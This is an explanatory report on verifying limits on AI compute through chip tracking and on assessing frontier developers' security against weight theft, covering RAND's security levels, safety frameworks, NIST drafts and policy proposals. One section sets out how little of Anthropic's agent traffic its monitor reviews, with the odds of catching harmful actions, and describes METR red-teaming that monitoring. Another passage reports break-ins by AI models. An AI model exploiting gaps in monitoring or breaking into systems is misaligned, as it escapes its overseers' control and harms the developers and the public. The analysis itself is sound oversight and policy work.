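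Signed records of training are much less advanced. Ansari puts them, along with secure counters and FlexHEG, in a category for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Confidential computing, which developers use to protect weights, could help by confirming which code a chip is running. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that it did not yet work across several AI chips. But Intel (2026) lists a service that can check several H100 or B200 chips, and CC Summit (2026) advertised a talk on extending Nvidia's checks to whole racks and groups of machines. Verifying a frontier training run would require checks that cover thousands of chips and resist tampering by an owner with physical access to all of them.

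### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly rely on what developers report. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but Ansari finds no independent technical way to verify reported figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

The proposed US Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

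Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March version of the Act that gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that owners could move incriminating chips before a predictable visit. The criticism is sound, and the department could address it by requiring inspections at short notice.

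The act is designed to catch smugglers, so it would do little to verify an agreement between rivals. Knowing that a chip is in Malaysia doesn't show whether it is training a model. The act would also give China no evidence about chips inside the United States, and China would want that evidence before accepting a limit.

### Objections to putting checks in chips

The most serious security objection is that every chip would gain a new weakness. Some designs require the chip to renew a licence regularly, and one would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Anyone who stole the keys that authorise licences, or took control of the office that issues the licences, might be able to disable data centres across a country.

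This objection is much stronger against off-switches than against location checks. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, plans to propose compulsory licences next year. An agreement doesn't need an off-switch to be verifiable, because governments can respond to a violation by imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement.

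Governments may also suspect that a rival's chips contain hidden functions. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* mentions Chinese allegations of backdoors and kill switches, which Nvidia denies. FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source components so that anyone can examine the checking logic. Inspectors would also need to take apart randomly chosen chips to check that the factory followed the published design.

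Privacy is a further concern. Fleet Intelligence sends data about a customer's machines to a service that Nvidia runs, and a government might demand access to that data. Longview prefers designs that reveal only what a rule requires, such as the country where a chip is located rather than its exact position. Revealing so little is harder when the rule limits training, because evidence of what a chip has computed can expose trade secrets.

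Chipmakers have also questioned whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could meet the requirements. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia later decided to make foreign customers use Fleet Intelligence, which is better evidence that some form of tracking is practical.

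The act's effect on sales is uncertain, and both sides of the debate have a financial interest in the answer. *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that opponents of the act fear losing exports, while three companies that develop location technology predict higher sales and faster export approvals.

The time required may be the hardest objection to overcome. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 1.5 to four years to develop and another four to spread widely, for a total of 5.5 to eight years. Even if new chips then provided nearly all the world's computing power, many of the 20.2 million older ones might still work, and 10,000 of them could exceed a limit of 10^25 operations within a month.

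An agreement signed sooner would have to rely on other methods for existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that gathers all AI chips into monitored buildings with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, and switches off any that inspectors can't verify. A complete halt would be easier to check than a limit, because inspectors don't need to know what a chip is computing if it has no power. Funders who think governments might want an agreement within five years should therefore favour inspection methods, outside sensors and housings that work with existing chips over mechanisms that need a new generation of hardware.

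## Judging whether an AI developer's security is good enough

Inspectors at a rival government's data centre can at least measure its power supply for themselves. Someone judging an AI developer's security often has to rely on what the developer chooses to reveal. Funders, customers and regulators can still learn a lot by asking five questions in order:

1. Which assets does the assessment cover?
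2. Which attackers should the defences stop?
3. What evidence shows that they would?
4. Who checked the evidence, and what could they see?
5. What has changed since?

The first two answers determine what a reader can conclude from the others. For example, a convincing test of defences against criminals reveals little about how they would hold up against a state, and guarding the model weights well does not protect research ideas on a shared drive.

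### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, RAND's level for withstanding criminal syndicates and insiders. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the rating, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

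Two former American officials commented on the record about Anthropic's and OpenAI's security. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' practices, said that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026). Rosen is now research director at the think tank IAPS (World Journal, *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, criticised the companies' efforts and called for compulsory improvements. Neuberger already had a connection to the framework, as RAND had thanked her for contributing to its 2024 study.

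*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair reason to treat the rating as approximate, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because an outsider may miss a weakness, such as a forgotten copy of the weights, as well as a strong defence.

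Anthropic designed its protections for model weights to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to an appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026), which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes in detail. The company didn't aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that combine several new zero-days, and it added that no frontier developer could yet stop them. Anthropic's admission about itself is strong evidence, because the company knows its own systems and gains little by making them sound weak. Its claim about rivals is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect their systems and looks better if they have the same problem.

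Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. RAND expects SL3 to withstand insiders such as a disgruntled senior researcher, whereas ASL-3 is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. A developer could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which fits Rosen's description.

The definition of "insider" needs checking. Anthropic's policy has defined sophisticated insiders partly by their access to systems that process weights. Critics have argued that this definition could include people at the cloud companies that host its models, which would leave them out of scope too. Others read "insider" as meaning only Anthropic's own staff. An assessor should ask for a list of everyone whose access the developer has left out of scope, including people it doesn't employ.

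### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

Frontier developers publish frameworks that link a model's abilities to the protection it needs. The table summarises three of them. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their 2025 frameworks, so an assessor should check for later changes.

| Developer | What triggers protection | Protection | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
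| Anthropic | A model at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Anthropic can change its policy, and recommends stronger protection for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Controls that meet OpenAI's own standard, with safeguards during development as well once an ability is "Critical" | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
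| Google DeepMind | Serious help with weapons of mass destruction or hacking | SL2 | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
| Google DeepMind | Large acceleration of AI research | SL3 | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of AI research | SL4 | The same |

These frameworks can treat similar dangers differently. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would try to keep it from criminal groups, while Google DeepMind recommends SL2, which only covers professional hackers making a moderate effort. Google DeepMind reserves its highest level for models that could do AI research by themselves, which a thief could use to build better models. OpenAI uses its own scale, so outsiders need details of its controls to compare them with RAND's levels.

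Anthropic made some of its promises more conditional in February 2026, when it adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks everyone should have to do. It keeps ASL-3 for Anthropic's own models, and its recommendations for the industry include RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic has not committed to following these recommendations if other developers ignore them.

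*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses further retreats listed by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Version 3 dropped Anthropic's commitment to unilaterally slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic also created a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for models it uses only internally. The lack of binding rules matters for security because a company may keep its most capable model in-house, and that model is a particularly attractive target.

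A developer can also weaken a security promise without changing the security measures, by making the trigger harder to reach. In August, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons to models that could substitute for scarce human expertise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about dangers that arise in other ways. thezvi also accepts that developers sometimes need to relax a rule when they have good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. An assessor should compare the wording of each trigger with earlier versions and check which models the change affected.

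### The standards being written for data centres

A common standard would make developers easier to compare than their own frameworks do. The American government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and in July 2026 NIST published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) to prepare for them. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) produced the draft jointly.

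Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's existing guidance for scientific supercomputers. It divides a system into zones for access, management, computing and storage, and an AI data centre has the same four. But several differences leave gaps in the older guidance:

- The access zone handles requests from customers and their software, and also brings in outside data, so it is more exposed to attack.
- Several customers may share the same machines, and one of them might break out of its own area to read another's data or reach the weights.
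- Hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, which makes it harder for monitoring software to recognise an attack.
- The storage zone holds raw data, partly processed data and finished models, and each may need a different level of protection.

The draft also discusses limiting how fast data can enter and leave some high-security centres. However, Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment. They leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to related work. A framework for the whole data centre is still in development. Private companies can choose whether to follow the guidance.

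A company could therefore follow the whole draft and still be at SL2, because an employee could copy the weights. RAND is working on a standard for SL3. It will be more useful for testing the claims about OpenAI and Anthropic if it also covers buildings, suppliers and staff.

Delays in writing security standards for data centres could be expensive. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI warned that even the most advanced centres then under construction were probably vulnerable to theft and sabotage. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, feared that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level of security. If he is right, a company that waits for a final standard before changing its designs may have to replace newly finished buildings.

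### Passing a checklist or surviving an attack

Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its model weights. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access, a block on running unapproved programs, hardware keys for logging in, and hourly identity checks for privileged accounts. An auditor could confirm that all ten exist without learning whether an attacker could get around them.

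The public version of the risk report makes this especially hard to judge. rud.is notes that Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify which six. A reader can't tell whether the cap on outgoing data covers every copy of the weights or has an important exception. The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of exceptions would help a thief, but an outside assessor needs to see the exceptions before giving the company credit for the controls.

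A checklist that records only whether a developer monitors its AI models can mislead, because the monitoring may cover very little. Anthropic uses AI models to review records of its own internal use, but in one broad category of traffic where models use tools, a monitor examines only 0.2% of the records. If it picks records at random and no other monitor covers them, it has a one-in-500 chance of examining any particular action, and about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998^100) of examining at least one of 100 harmful actions by an agent. It would still have to recognise that action as harmful.

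Attacking a system to test it can reveal weaknesses that a checklist misses. Early in 2026, a staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

Surviving one attack is weak evidence of good security. Suppose a developer wants to show that a certain class of attacker would succeed less than 20% of the time. If the true rate were 20%, the attackers would fail 14 independent attempts in a row only about 4% of the time (0.8^14), so the developer would need to survive 14 attempts to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. Those attempts would cost $140 million at RAND's maximum budget for a standard state operation, and $14 billion at its maximum for a top-priority one.

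Testers can learn more for less money by starting partway through an attack. For example, a developer that claims SL3 could give an outside team an ordinary researcher's login and a month to steal a harmless file as large as the weights. If the team succeeds, the claim is false, however well the developer scored on its checklist. If the team fails, the assessor still has to check suppliers, physical access and bribery, which this test leaves out.

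Checklists remain useful because testers can't examine every server, and an auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a repair has reached all of them. But Guo and Tomlinson warn that traditional audits record a single moment, while AI models and storage change constantly. They recommend automatic logging, which would let an auditor see whether a control worked throughout the year rather than only on the day of the visit.

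### Who checked, and how assessments mislead

A company's assessment of its own security can be honest and still leave out a system that is failing. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not working on the platforms that outside contractors used to rate Anthropic's models. The failure covered about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording suspicious exchanges. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, while the filters were still off, did not treat those platforms as a source of risk.

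Anthropic learned of a related weakness from an outside tip. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. Its later review of the unfiltered exchanges found no clear misuse. But the company concluded that other unknown problems were now more likely, and the February report would have given readers no reason to suspect these ones.

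Outside review helps only if the reviewers can see more than the company's own summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They work at METR, which expects different terms for future reviews. The review concerned the models' behaviour, so it can't serve as an independent check on the security of their weights.

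Even members of Congress have had trouble getting answers. Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three break-ins by AI models it had disclosed were the only ones. Anthropic reported a fourth in September. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports concerns among analysts and former government evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

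Anthropic could resolve its objection to the SL3 rating by giving RAND or another assessor the access RAND lacked. On the day the Financial Times published its report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have such access. An assessor could work under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the level reached, the attackers and systems covered, the date, and any power the company had to alter the findings. Attackers would learn little from this, but readers could judge how far to trust the rating.

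Averages can also hide a serious weakness, because an attacker can choose the weakest route. Broad grades hide even more. In 2025, two non-profits gave Anthropic a C+ and 35 out of 100 for its handling of catastrophic risks, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). Those grades were the highest any company received, but they don't show how hard it would be to steal Anthropic's model weights.

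Some developers have also treated a lack of visible theft as proof of safety. The Washington Times (2024) relays an insider's account of a security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's work. That argument works only if a thief would make the model public, and a state that stole one for intelligence or military use would have good reason to keep it secret.

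An assessment also goes out of date. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, and it mentioned an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Defences that were good enough for one model may be too weak for a more valuable one. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect because it is using more computing providers, whose security varies, attackers are gaining better AI tools, and tighter limits on distillation are making theft more attractive. A developer should therefore commission a new assessment after a major incident, when it adds a data centre or cloud supplier, and before it finishes training a much more capable model.

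### Whether governments should require more

Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with developers, while Neuberger also wants it to compel them to improve. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* likewise argues for government help, citing the growing number and skill of Chinese cyber operations. Help alone may not be enough, because a company that accepts expert advice can still decide that following it would cost too much.

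Supporters of compulsory rules also worry that developers who wait until a model is dangerous will be too late to protect it. War on the Rocks (2025) criticises the American government's light-touch approach on the grounds that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. This argument is convincing for buildings and chips, but less so for access restrictions, which a developer can tighten quickly once it decides to.

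Rosen acknowledges that isolating systems and restricting employees' access would slow the work of improving models and have a real economic cost. If stricter rules slowed a developer's research by 10%, an invented figure, the developer would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. If theft would erase a four-month lead, the rules would save at least as much time as they lost only if they reduced the yearly chance of theft by at least 30 percentage points. This calculation ignores the harm that a thief could do with the model. People who think that harm could be catastrophic will accept a much smaller reduction.

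How much security rules disadvantage a developer also depends on who has to follow them. A company that slows down voluntarily loses ground to its competitors. If every American developer has to meet the same standard, none of them gains on the others, but foreign developers may catch up. Rich companies can also afford a fixed standard more easily. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes tests for government action on automated AI research that would also suit security rules. Measures should do little harm if the feared risks never appear, avoid putting cautious developers at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that somebody could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. A requirement limited to the most capable models would meet these tests better than one for the whole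 industry.

Lawmakers have so far made more progress on disclosure than on required levels of protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not specify which attackers they must be able to stop. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that in November 2026 California proposed independent monitors for developers and emergency shutdown powers. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would set minimum rules nationwide.

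Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the company's explanation that the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic says any federal law that does this should set a very strong standard, but thezvi thinks the draft does not. If courts are to rely on evaluators, the law would also have to guarantee evaluators access to internal systems, or Anthropic's objection to RAND would apply to them too.

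Governments could reasonably start with independent assessments of the most capable developers, giving assessors full access and having them test the defences with attacks. They could then require SL3 by a fixed date, because most of its measures use existing technology and leave everyday research possible. Requiring SL4 immediately would be a mistake if the leading companies have not fully reached SL3, since regulators would have to ignore violations or halt the companies' work. Builders of new data centres, however, should already have to leave room for SL4 protections, because adding them later could cost far more and might be impossible.
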